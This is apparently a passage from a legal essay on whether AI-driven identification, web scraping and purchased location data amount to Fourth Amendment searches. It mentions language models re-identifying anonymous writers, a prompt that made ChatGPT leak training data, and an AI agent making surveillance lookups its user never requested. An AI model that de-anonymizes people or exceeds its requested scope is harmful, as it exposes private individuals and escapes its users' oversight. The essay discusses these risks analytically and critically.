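| 100,000 | 0.7 | 10 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7% |

A hit among 100,000 people is a useful lead because it leaves police with about eleven names. But it is weak evidence against any one of them, and a chance of about one in fifteen seems well short of probable cause. The same arithmetic applies when police compare a face with a large database.

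Further evidence can raise the figure quickly. Suppose "latefrost" once described a hailstorm that hit only one part of Dayton, and a tenth of the candidates live in that part. If Kemp is one of them, the chance that she is the writer rises from 6.5% to 41%. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 88%. As with the signs of Kemp's illness, related clues would add less. A clue that the tool has already used adds nothing, so if it picked Kemp partly because she gardens, an officer who sees roses in front of her house has no new reason to think she is the writer.

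A more cautious tool would make fewer false matches but miss more people. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, a version of their system could find at least 9% of those matches with 90% of its answers correct. This calculation is fragile because it requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match. A system could make no mistakes on 5,000 such accounts and still have a false-match rate hundreds of times too high.

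### Rewriting the text

Removing names and places from a text only partly protects its writer. When Staab and colleagues removed them with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The tool helped less when a fact had to be inferred than when the writer had stated it outright. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in the 143 interviews described above, and at least one system could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

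In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared several kinds of rewriting on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose speakers an agent could identify. They used three models to try to re-identify the speakers from each rewritten version. They also measured how much useful content survived by checking which combinations of facts about a speaker's background and views a reader could still recover.

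| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software that removes names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| The method of Li and colleagues, which first looks for each speaker's own revealing details | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
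| Random changes to individual words, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Good rewriting can therefore protect most speakers, but it loses about a quarter of the useful content. Li and colleagues do not guarantee that it will work against future models. Rewriting also has to happen before publication. Kemp could disguise her next forum post, but she could not change her friend's wedding album, the records of her car or the copies others have made of her old posts.

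Other defenses depend on the model refusing to cooperate. Wen and Li found that instructing models to protect privacy reduced the average rate of correct identification from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already turned up in its searches. Companies can build such instructions into their own services, but two of the five best configurations in the main test used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the instructions. Chen and colleagues also planted misleading instructions and false data on people's own web pages, but this almost never confused their agent.

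### What used to be expensive

In *Jones* and *Carpenter*, justices reasoned that the expense of following people once protected them, because police could afford it only in important cases. The studies show a similar fall in the cost of inferring things about people from text. Lermen and colleagues argue that their systems rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognize, and that the main change is the price. At $4 an attempt, trying to name all 100,000 members of a forum would cost $400,000. If a human investigator needed even two hours for each member, the same job would take about 100 people a year.

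The price of analyzing photographs has fallen just as clearly, but the cheap answers are often too vague to locate someone's home. Neither kind of tool can follow everyone, because both depend on what people, their friends and their employers have put online, whereas a GPS tracker works on any car.

A tracker also gives police a fairly reliable record, whereas these systems often give them a guess that someone has to check. Checking still takes so much work that Chen and colleagues, who verified about 8,000 facts by hand, limited their main test to 30 people. Police who want a warrant should have to do some of that work, but an insurer screening thousands of applicants may find it cheaper to accept the mistakes.

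## Whether a public web interface is a lawful vantage point

The AI systems in those experiments worked mostly from pages that anyone can open. The argument's fifth premise is that such a page is like a public street, so anyone who may load it is in a lawful position to look at everything it shows.

It is usually obvious where the public may stand on a street, but a website has no physical place to stand. A reader's browser sends a request to a company's computer, which either returns a copy of the page or refuses. Four features of a website could mark where public access ends.

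| Boundary | How it works | Example from Judith Kemp's case | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The site shows the page only to people with an account or an invitation | A friend shares the wedding album with her contacts only | A locked door |
| Technical block | Software lets people read but tries to stop automated programs | The gardening forum sets a puzzle for visitors who load pages too fast | A doorman |
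| Written prohibition | Terms of service, or a robots.txt file addressed to automated programs, say what visitors may not do | The forum's terms ban copying members' posts | A "No Trespassing" sign |
| Social expectation | Nothing stops or warns the visitor, but few people would expect the conduct | An insurer copies everything "latefrost" has ever written | Staring through a neighbor's window from the pavement |

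### The gates test

Courts have compared these boundaries mainly in cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. It punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorized access.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the CFAA when he took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion, quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, calls for "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it. Van Buren could open the plate records, so his motive was irrelevant. Barrett feared that the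 government's reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking computer-use policies. As Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out, she did not explain how someone must get past a gate to break the law. She also left open whether a written policy can close a gate.

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the test to public web pages. hiQ used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles, then sold employers predictions about which of their staff other firms were most likely to recruit. LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred most bots, though not Google's, and its systems blocked about 95 million scraping attempts a day. In 2017, LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop.

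The court upheld a temporary order requiring LinkedIn to give hiQ access to public profiles. It distinguished computers that are open to everyone from those that require permission. Public profiles are open to everyone, so they have "no gates to lift or lower." Congress had compared hacking to breaking and entering, which makes little sense for a page that anyone can open. On this reasoning, visiting those pages after LinkedIn had banned it did not make hiQ a hacker.

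The court decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the CFAA, so the ruling is more tentative than its reputation suggests. The trial judge later ruled for LinkedIn on breach of contract, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2024), and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

### Scraping while logged out

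A contract binds only those who agree to it, and a company that scrapes a site without logging in may never have agreed to the site's terms. Bright Data, an Israeli firm, offered 615 million Instagram records for $860,000, including names, biographies and business email addresses. Meta sued because its terms forbid automated collection. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the same trial judge, Edward Chen of the Northern District of California, ruled against Meta. He found no evidence that Bright Data had collected anything while logged in. Meta's terms governed "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and he held that scraping public pages while logged out was not use.

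Meta also showed that Bright Data could defeat CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated programs. Chen thought this was very different from getting past a password. A CAPTCHA slows some visitors down, but the content behind it remains open to the public.

Later in 2024, another California judge dismissed similar claims by X, formerly Twitter. Proskauer (2024), the law firm that represented Bright Data, quotes him as writing that X wanted to set up "its own private copyright system" over posts that belong to other people.

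In the Meta case, Meta said that Bright Data had supplied some Instagram data that was no longer public. Judge Chen replied that Bright Data might have collected it before the user changed her settings. That was a good answer to the charge that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, but it also shows how a dataset differs from a view of the street. Someone who draws her curtains hides her living room from everyone who passes afterwards, but a user who makes her account private doesn't hide the data already collected from those who buy the dataset.

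### A door that opens only for people

In 2026 the disputes shifted to technical blocks and to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology at issue was SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep bots out of its search results. SearchGuard sends each unfamiliar visitor a challenge in the form of a small program. A person's browser solves it without the person noticing, while software sending huge numbers of queries usually fails. SerpApi, a company that sells search results, allegedly disguised its queries as human ones and shared a solved challenge with browsers that had not solved it themselves.

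Two federal judges ruled on SearchGuard within eleven days. On July 20, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's own suit, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She reasoned that many search results contain nothing under copyright, so a system that guards them does not control access to a copyrighted work. Where the results did include licensed images, Google had not shown that their owners had authorized the block. She dismissed the rest of the case in November but gave Google 21 days to try again, according to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

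On July 31, Judge Paul Engelmayer of New York let most of a parallel suit go ahead. Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other scrapers, unable to get into its site, took its members' posts from Google, opening almost three billion results pages in two weeks. It also sued Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool. The defendants argued that a measure cannot control access to text that anyone may read. Engelmayer disagreed, drawing a comparison with face recognition that opens the door of a house "for residents but not for other visitors" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026).

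The two results partly reflect drafting, since Reddit had described its licensing terms with Google in detail and Google had said little about its own licenses. But Engelmayer's reasoning also challenges the argument's second premise. If a page can be open to people and closed to programs, a machine may not be entitled to access everything a person can. His comparison to a house slightly favors Reddit, because a house admits a few residents and SearchGuard admits nearly everyone with a browser. A closer comparison would be a shop that welcomes all customers but forbids filming, which few people would call private.

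### Permission to enter is a separate question from privacy

In all these cases, the courts decided whether a company may enter a computer or copy its contents, not whether collecting the data violates the privacy of the people it describes. Those people were not parties, and the statutes protect computers from intruders and copyrighted works from copying.

In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit doubted that people who make their profiles public expect privacy in them, and noted that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters alerts about changes to members' profiles. But the court was comparing the two companies' potential losses, on thin evidence. It also quoted the trial judge's remark that a public setting does not mean a user wants third parties to collect her data "for all purposes."

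The gates test does not settle whether police may access a web page, because the CFAA exempts lawfully authorized law enforcement investigations. Whether officers were lawfully present also does not determine whether they conducted a search. The agents in *Oliver* trespassed without conducting a search, while the agents in *Kyllo* conducted one from a public street. Harvesting a web page could likewise be a search even if the CFAA allowed access, or not be a search even if the CFAA prohibited it.

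Another weakness of the first three boundaries is that companies control them. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court refused to make "a crazy quilt of the Fourth Amendment" by letting a telephone company's billing practices determine what it protected. If Kemp's forum added a login in March to attract advertisers and dropped it in June, her constitutional rights would change with each business decision. Social expectation avoids this problem and fits the *Katz* test best, but it still depends partly on the other three because people form their expectations partly by noticing what sites lock.

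Engelmayer came closest to considering the interests of the people who write posts when he accepted that scraping could harm Reddit's reputation by defeating the delete button that encourages members to write candidly about subjects such as addiction, fertility and mental health. Reddit's claim concerns its own reputation, but the underlying point applies to Kemp. If she deletes her complaint about the sweet peas tomorrow, anyone who copied it last week will still have it.

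### Police software on file-sharing networks

The closest Fourth Amendment precedents for automated collection involve file-sharing networks, whose users let strangers download files directly from their computers. In *United States v. Ganoe* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a folder that anyone with the same free program could open.

*United States v. Borowy* (2010) went further. Borowy had tried to turn on a setting to hide his files, but it did not work. An FBI agent ran a keyword search on the network. Software unavailable to the public calculated a code from the contents of each file in the results and flagged those matching known images of child sexual abuse, including one of Borowy's. The agent then used an ordinary function of the file-sharing program to list all of the roughly 240 files Borowy was sharing. The court held that this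 was not a search. It described the flagging software as "a sorting mechanism" that saved the agent from going through exposed files one by one.

Police have since automated the first step too. The Child Protection System queries file-sharing networks continuously and records which internet addresses offer known illegal files. In *United States v. Thomas* (2013), a federal judge in Vermont held that this was not a search either, because the system gathered only what people's computers were offering to everyone on the network.

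These rulings support the fifth premise and, to a lesser extent, the second. But they involve unusually narrow collection. Like a drug-sniffing dog, the software looks for things nobody may lawfully possess, and it does not infer who is ill or who is seeing whom.

A case from Oregon shows that being able to reach a file doesn't always make it lawful for police to look at it. A woman's computer automatically joined the unsecured wireless network of her neighbor, John Ahrndt, and showed her his shared music library, which contained files with alarming names. A sheriff's deputy had her open one. In 2013 a federal judge suppressed the evidence because nothing showed that Ahrndt had meant to share his files with anyone. Borowy had not meant to share his either, but he had chosen a program designed for sharing. Most of Kemp's posts are like Borowy's folder in this respect. The friend's album is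 harder to classify, since Kemp did not choose to publish it.

### Bitcoin's public ledger

Bitcoin, a digital currency, keeps a public record of every payment. The record lists the sending and receiving addresses, which are long strings of characters, but not their owners' names. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), federal agents were investigating a website that sold child sexual abuse material for bitcoin. They hired a firm to work out which addresses belonged to the site. They then subpoenaed Coinbase, a currency exchange, for the names of customers who had sent bitcoin to those addresses, and Gratkowski was among them.

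The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the ledger, because anyone can read it. It held the same about Coinbase's records, relying on *Miller*, the bank records case.

The ledger does not show which addresses belong together, so analysts must infer this. If one payment draws money from addresses A and B, whoever made it probably controls both, because spending from each address requires its own secret key. If a later payment draws from B and C, the analyst adds C to the group. A large site may have thousands of addresses that can be linked this way. The method fails when several people deliberately pool their payments in one transaction, and one such mistake can merge two strangers' entire histories.

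The court described this kind of analysis and treated it as a consequence of the ledger being public. That fits the earlier conclusion that inference alone is not a search, and *Gratkowski* is probably the best precedent for the whole argument about AI. But the inference in that case identified only the website's addresses. Agents learned Gratkowski's name by legally compelling Coinbase to provide it, so the case does not establish that police may identify a person from public records by analysis alone. Bitcoin users have also chosen a system that publishes every payment, unlike someone who happens to cross a lawn at a wedding.

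### Open accounts and false friends

Judges have had little difficulty with police reading open social media. In *People v. Harris* (2012), which concerned an Occupy Wall Street protester, a New York judge compared posting a tweet to screaming out of a window. The comparison is fair for reading one man's tweets but less apt for software that follows everybody's. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union published records about Geofeedia, a company whose software helped police monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off Geofeedia's access to their data, which they could do without a court deciding whether the monitoring had been a search.

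Fake accounts are the borderline case. In *Everett v. State* (2018), a detective had used a false profile to become a man's Facebook friend. The man posted a picture showing a gun, which he could not legally own, and police used the picture to get a warrant. The Delaware Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he showed a friend who turned out to be an officer. It drew on older cases such as *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect people who mistakenly confide in an informer.

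Massachusetts's highest court reached a similar result in *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022) but declined to adopt a blanket rule. An undercover officer had sent Carrasquillo a friend request on Snapchat, and he accepted it without knowing who had sent it. The court relied on his failure to control who could see his posts, so someone who vets every request might have a stronger privacy claim.

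These decisions don't support the fifth premise, because a page that opens only to accepted friends is not a public interface. Police get in by persuading someone to admit them. Automating the persuasion makes it doubtful that this should always be allowed. A human informer needs months and can befriend only so many people, but a language model could run thousands of convincing personas. The *Hoffa* rule relies on people choosing their confidants carefully, which is hard to do if a large share of the candidates work for the police.

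Facebook's terms forbid fake accounts, and in 2018 it told the police in Memphis, Tennessee, to stop using them after officers had befriended activists through an account named "Bob Smith." A company's written prohibition does not decide whether police have conducted a search, just as the no-trespassing signs around Oliver's field did not.

### Questions that draw out what no page displays

Some interfaces answer queries as well as displaying pages. Suppose Kemp's school district offers a public tool that reports how many of its 600 employees have claimed for neurological treatment. To protect individuals, it gives no figures for groups smaller than ten. Someone asks about all 600 employees and gets the answer 9. He then asks about everyone except music teachers aged fifty-four and gets 8. If Kemp is the only such teacher, he knows that she made a claim, although the tool never gave a figure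 about her. A program could send thousands of similar pairs of queries to cover the entire staff.

Chatbots can leak information in a similar way. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details, by telling it to repeat one word forever.

This looks much like moving the turntable in *Hicks*. Officer Nelson could not read the serial number until he turned the equipment, and the second question about the staff serves only to reveal something the district kept hidden. Subtracting 8 from 9 is only an inference, so if there was a search, it must have been asking that question.

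The comparison has a problem because a web server sends every page in response to a request. If getting a computer to produce something counted as moving an object, opening a newspaper's home page would be a search. A court would have to separate the questions a tool is built to answer from combinations of questions designed to defeat its safeguards, and each question here is ordinary by itself. Nelson was also handling equipment in somebody's apartment, whereas this tool belongs to the district and is open to the public. Kemp would have to show that police had searched something of hers.

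*Bond*, the case about the squeezed luggage, may be a better guide, because the decision depended on what strangers usually do. A court could ask whether anyone would expect members of the public to query a statistics page in this way. That test would not affect ordinary browsing, but it would still go further than *Bond* did, since the bag belonged to the passenger.

### Copying everything at once

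Bulk copying presents the opposite difficulty, because anybody may read each of the copied pages. The natural comparison is *Jardines*, in which the implied license to knock at a door did not cover bringing a drug-sniffing dog. Someone who posts on a gardening forum invites strangers to read and reply, but it is much less clear that she invites a program to copy years of her posts and compare them with a wedding album.

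The majority in *Jardines* could rely on property, since the porch was part of Jardines's home, but a forum's computers are not part of Kemp's home. The majority could also rely on the familiar custom that visitors may approach a front door, and the customs of the web are less settled. Search engines copy pages in bulk, and most site owners welcome it. LinkedIn allowed Google's bots while it was blocking hiQ's. Copying on a huge scale is therefore normal, and people would object to its purpose.

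But a court applying *Jardines* has to infer the visitor's purpose from his behavior. In that case, the drug-sniffing dog showed that the detective had come to search. A police program and a search engine may send a forum exactly the same requests, and nobody could tell from those requests which one was building a profile of Judith Kemp. The analogy works better when a program looks for one named person across a hundred sites, because the pattern of requests then reveals its purpose, though no single site would have a record of the whole pattern.

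The fifth premise is therefore sound when a person or program uses an open page's ordinary functions to read what it displays, and the file-sharing and Bitcoin cases support it to roughly that extent. They do not establish that a lawful vantage point includes access to whatever a cleverly designed program can get a site's computers to release. They also do not resolve the problem of aggregation, which *Chatrie* left open for information gathered in public.

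### The case for open pages

A stricter boundary could also restrict researchers and watchdog groups, since much of what outsiders know about large platforms comes from data collected without the platforms' permission. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles to test whether hiring websites discriminated, and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal judge held that their plan would not violate the CFAA. In 2024 another judge dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts for a report on hate speech. He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published.

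Blocking scrapers can also affect competition. The Ninth Circuit suspected that LinkedIn had shut hiQ out to make room for its own similar product. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Google built its business by scraping the web, and that barriers meant to make AI companies pay also lock out everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, describes counterclaims alleging that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024.

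This is a strong argument against letting website owners decide who may read public pages, but a much weaker one for letting police harvest them. Because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government, a court could require a warrant before police compile someone's posts without closing any pages to journalists or rival search engines. Technical blocks also protect privacy less than they seem to. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* notes that Reddit had already licensed its members' posts to Google and OpenAI. If Kemp's forum made a similar deal, a perfect block against scrapers would still leave "latefrost" available to any company that paid.

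## Government purchase and AI analysis of data open to anyone

Government agencies can also buy data that is for sale to anyone. The fifth premise, that a public interface is a lawful vantage point, extends naturally to the claim that whatever anyone may buy is as open as whatever anyone may see. If so, an agency that buys a year of records of Judith Kemp's movements has done no more than an officer who watches her cross the street.

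### How location records reach an agency

Much of the data comes from advertising. When a phone app has space for an advertisement, an exchange often auctions the space while the screen loads. The exchange sends potential bidders information about the phone, which may include its location and an advertising number that stays the same across apps. Losing bidders also receive this information, and some keep it. Brokers combine and sell these records. Bang and Gallagher of Bloomberg News report that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought location and browsing data that brokers repackaged from advertising marketplaces.

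The records usually contain no names, but a phone that is at Kemp's house at night and at her school on weekdays is almost certainly hers.

The Defense Department's manual for its intelligence staff, DoD Manual 5240.01 (2016), defines publicly available information to include whatever the public can find online, observe casually, or get by subscription or purchase. A 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, also treated commercially available information as a kind of publicly available information. But it warned that agencies could now buy facts about nearly everyone that they could once have learned only by targeting a particular person. In 2024 the Director's office told agencies to add safeguards for the most sensitive purchases.

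The manual's definition fits newspapers and trade directories well but location records badly. Kemp's neighbors can't realistically buy hers, because brokers generally sell in bulk and many choose their customers. If actual public use matters, as it did to five justices in *Riley*, the helicopter case, then being for sale in a market that hardly any private person uses is weaker evidence that information is public than being visible from a street.

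### Whether a purchase is a search

The government's argument starts from the fact that brokers sell data voluntarily. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines from an adult bookstore, and police then arrested the clerk for distributing obscene material. The Supreme Court held that the detective had not searched the shop by looking at goods on display or seized the magazines by buying them. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, by contrast, the government had compelled companies to hand over records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for commercial data. Fortune (2026) notes that the government has often claimed that buying and analyzing Americans' data in bulk is legal.

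*Macon* is less helpful than it looks because the clerk who objected to the purchase had made the sale himself. A data broker, by contrast, sells records about people who take no part in the sale and mostly don't know about it.

*Chatrie* weakens the rest of the argument. The search in that case was acquiring the location data, and police acquire data whether they buy it or get a court order for it. The Court also refused to treat sharing a location with Google as giving up all privacy in it. If phone users keep an expectation of privacy that Google cannot give up for them, it is hard to see how a broker could give it up by selling their data.

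The government could reply that Google kept Location History largely to itself, while brokers offer their records to many firms, so people can expect less privacy in brokers' records. This argument is circular in the way Justice Marshall criticized in *Smith*, because it would deny people the right to object to a practice on the basis of that same practice, which they never accepted. For phone locations, the case against warrantless purchase is therefore stronger than the case for it, but *Chatrie* did not decide the question. The case against is much weaker for plate records and forum posts, which the Supreme Court has not protected even when police collect them directly.

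Congress has regulated part of this market. As CRS explains, the Stored Communications Act restricts when phone, email and cloud companies may disclose customers' information, and to compel disclosure the government needs legal process ranging from a subpoena to a warrant. The Act prevents a phone company from selling a customer's records to the police. But it lets the company sell many of the same records to private buyers, and it does not cover most data brokers.

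The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed much of this gap by forbidding police and intelligence agencies to buy such records from brokers. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, despite the Biden administration's opposition, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its officials from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

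### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought publicly over the gap in the law with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

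Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. His objection essentially applies the mosaic theory through a contract. He thought that if such mass surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up.

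The department denied having such plans. Its spokesman said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had "no interest" in using AI for it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable," but other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.

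Anthropic and the department seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Under Secretary Emil Michael pressed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including locations, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that Amodei told his staff in a memo that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data." If the department regarded such analysis as lawful and did not call it mass surveillance, its denial is consistent with its request.

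The department's objection to a supplier's veto was partly reasonable. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance," so an analyst could not always have known what it prohibited. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time to ask for exceptions. But when a company declines one kind of work, its customer can still use another supplier, and Amodei offered to help the department switch.

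Anthropic did not change its position. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" and another prohibiting "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information." Purchased records could fall outside the second clause, because the department's manual calls them publicly available. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the department had not asked for analysis of purchased bulk data and the agreement did not permit it. His colleague Katrina Mulligan said the Pentagon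 had no legal authority to get or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept (2026) called this false, citing the 2022 intelligence report, which describes the Defense Department doing so.

On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a prohibition on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. The prohibition expressly covers buying or using commercially acquired personal information. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

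The addition dealt with the main gap, but Tech Policy Press and the digital rights group EFF criticized the word "deliberate." An analyst who searches a purchased dataset for a foreign spy's contacts may see a great deal about Americans without having set out to track any of them. OpenAI does have one practical advantage over Anthropic, which could not see how the department used Claude and had only a contract to rely on. The department can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI says this lets it check for violations.

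Two federal courts have since disagreed about how the government treated Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of California ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

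Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request. Neither lawsuit is about whether analyzing purchased data is a search, so a final victory for either side would leave that question open.

### Five places to put a limit

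Even if courts decide that agencies may buy this data, the law could still restrict what officers try to learn from it or how they use the results.

Someone robs three pharmacies around Dayton in a month. The police buy location records for 400,000 phones and, in one query, ask an AI system to find every phone that was near at least two of the robberies when they happened and describe its owner's home, work and regular visits. Kemp was collecting a prescription during one robbery and happened to drive past the pharmacy during another, so the system returns her name and her visits to a building that houses a neurology practice.

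If each innocent person's phone has an independent 1% chance of being near each robbery, about 119 of these phones will match. Requiring a phone to have been near all three robberies would reduce that to 0.4 on average.

The simplest limits require police to get a warrant, either before they buy the data or before they query it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has used a weaker limit on queries, requiring internal approval instead of a warrant. It told Congress in 2021 that it kept American phones' locations in a separate database and had approved queries of it five times in two and a half years.

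Orin Kerr, the critic of the mosaic theory, has argued for use restrictions on computer searches. When police search a computer under a warrant, they usually have to copy everything on it to find what the warrant describes. Kerr would allow the copying but bar police from using anything outside the warrant's scope. If the same rule applied to purchased data, police could run the query but use the results only to investigate the robberies.

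In *Digital Rummaging*, Ferguson draws on the Fourth Amendment's history to propose that courts ask whether police are seeking "otherwise secured information in an unparticularized or overbroad manner." Courts would consider whether a method gives police arbitrary power, goes beyond its original justification, intrudes on homes, papers, persons or effects, or exposes embarrassing private facts. He would apply this test alongside the two existing ones, even to searches with a warrant.

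Jane Bambauer's *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) defends some searches of everyone's data. In these searches, software starts from the details of a crime and shows police only the people who very probably committed it. Innocent people's records go unseen, and officers have less room to act on a hunch or a prejudice. Bambauer worries more about a government powerful enough to enforce every law against everyone, so she would reserve such searches for serious crimes.

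| Limit | What happens to the pharmacy query | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant before purchase | Probably stops it, since police have no suspect when they buy | Police lose the lead and depend on witnesses and cameras |
| Warrant before each query | Allows it only if a judge approves searching everyone's records | Some delay, or no search at all where courts reject such warrants |
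| Kerr's use restrictions | Allows all of it | Almost none here, but police must ignore other crimes they come across |
| Ferguson's rummaging test | Probably stops it, because it profiles about 119 people who did nothing | Police must narrow the query, and may have to give it up |
| Bambauer's filter | Stops this version, but could allow one that returns only phones near all three robberies | Police miss a robber who left his phone at home once |

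Only Kerr's rule would let an officer read about Kemp's appointments. He could not lawfully tell her school, but he would still know about them, and a ban on misuse works only if someone discovers the misuse. Use restrictions are a valuable second safeguard, because information that police obtain properly can still do harm later, but they are too weak to be the only safeguard.

Police who have no suspect may be unable to get a warrant for each query. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of unlimited authority that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether geofence warrants are valid. A judge who followed the 2024 ruling would reject the pharmacy query even if the police had excellent reasons for it.

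But some queries of this type are very narrow. CRS describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover investigator about his ChatGPT prompts, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal investigators got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. OpenAI might have had to search many people's conversations, but almost certainly only one person would match. Bambauer's approach explains why this seems much less troubling than profiling 119 pharmacy customers, but a rule against all suspectless queries would forbid both.

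AI also makes it harder to define a single query. A detective might ask an AI agent to find out who robbed the pharmacies. The agent could then search on its own for people who visit addiction clinics and check their browsing and debts, making hundreds of lookups that the detective never requested. Anthropic similarly warned the department that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." A limit on queries would therefore have to cover every lookup the system makes and require a log that someone outside the investigation can inspect.

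Limits on purchase are easier to enforce, because a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice. But they would not cover free material, such as the posts by "latefrost" on the gardening forum. Ferguson's test has a related weakness, because it protects "otherwise secured" information and the government would answer that a record on sale is not secured. Ferguson can point to *Boyd v. United States* (1886), in which the Supreme Court found a violation although officials had only demanded business invoices, without entering anyone's premises. But Boyd's invoices were not for sale, and a public forum post is even harder to describe as secured.

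An anti-authoritarian reading of the Fourth Amendment avoids this difficulty because it focuses on the power a method gives officials, whether or not the information was secret. This reading has good historical support. In *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), an English case that influenced the Amendment, royal agents had broken open locks and filled a sack with the papers of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, to prove that he had written an issue of a publication attacking the king. An agency that used AI to identify the author of an anonymous critic's posts would be pursuing much the same aim without a physical search.

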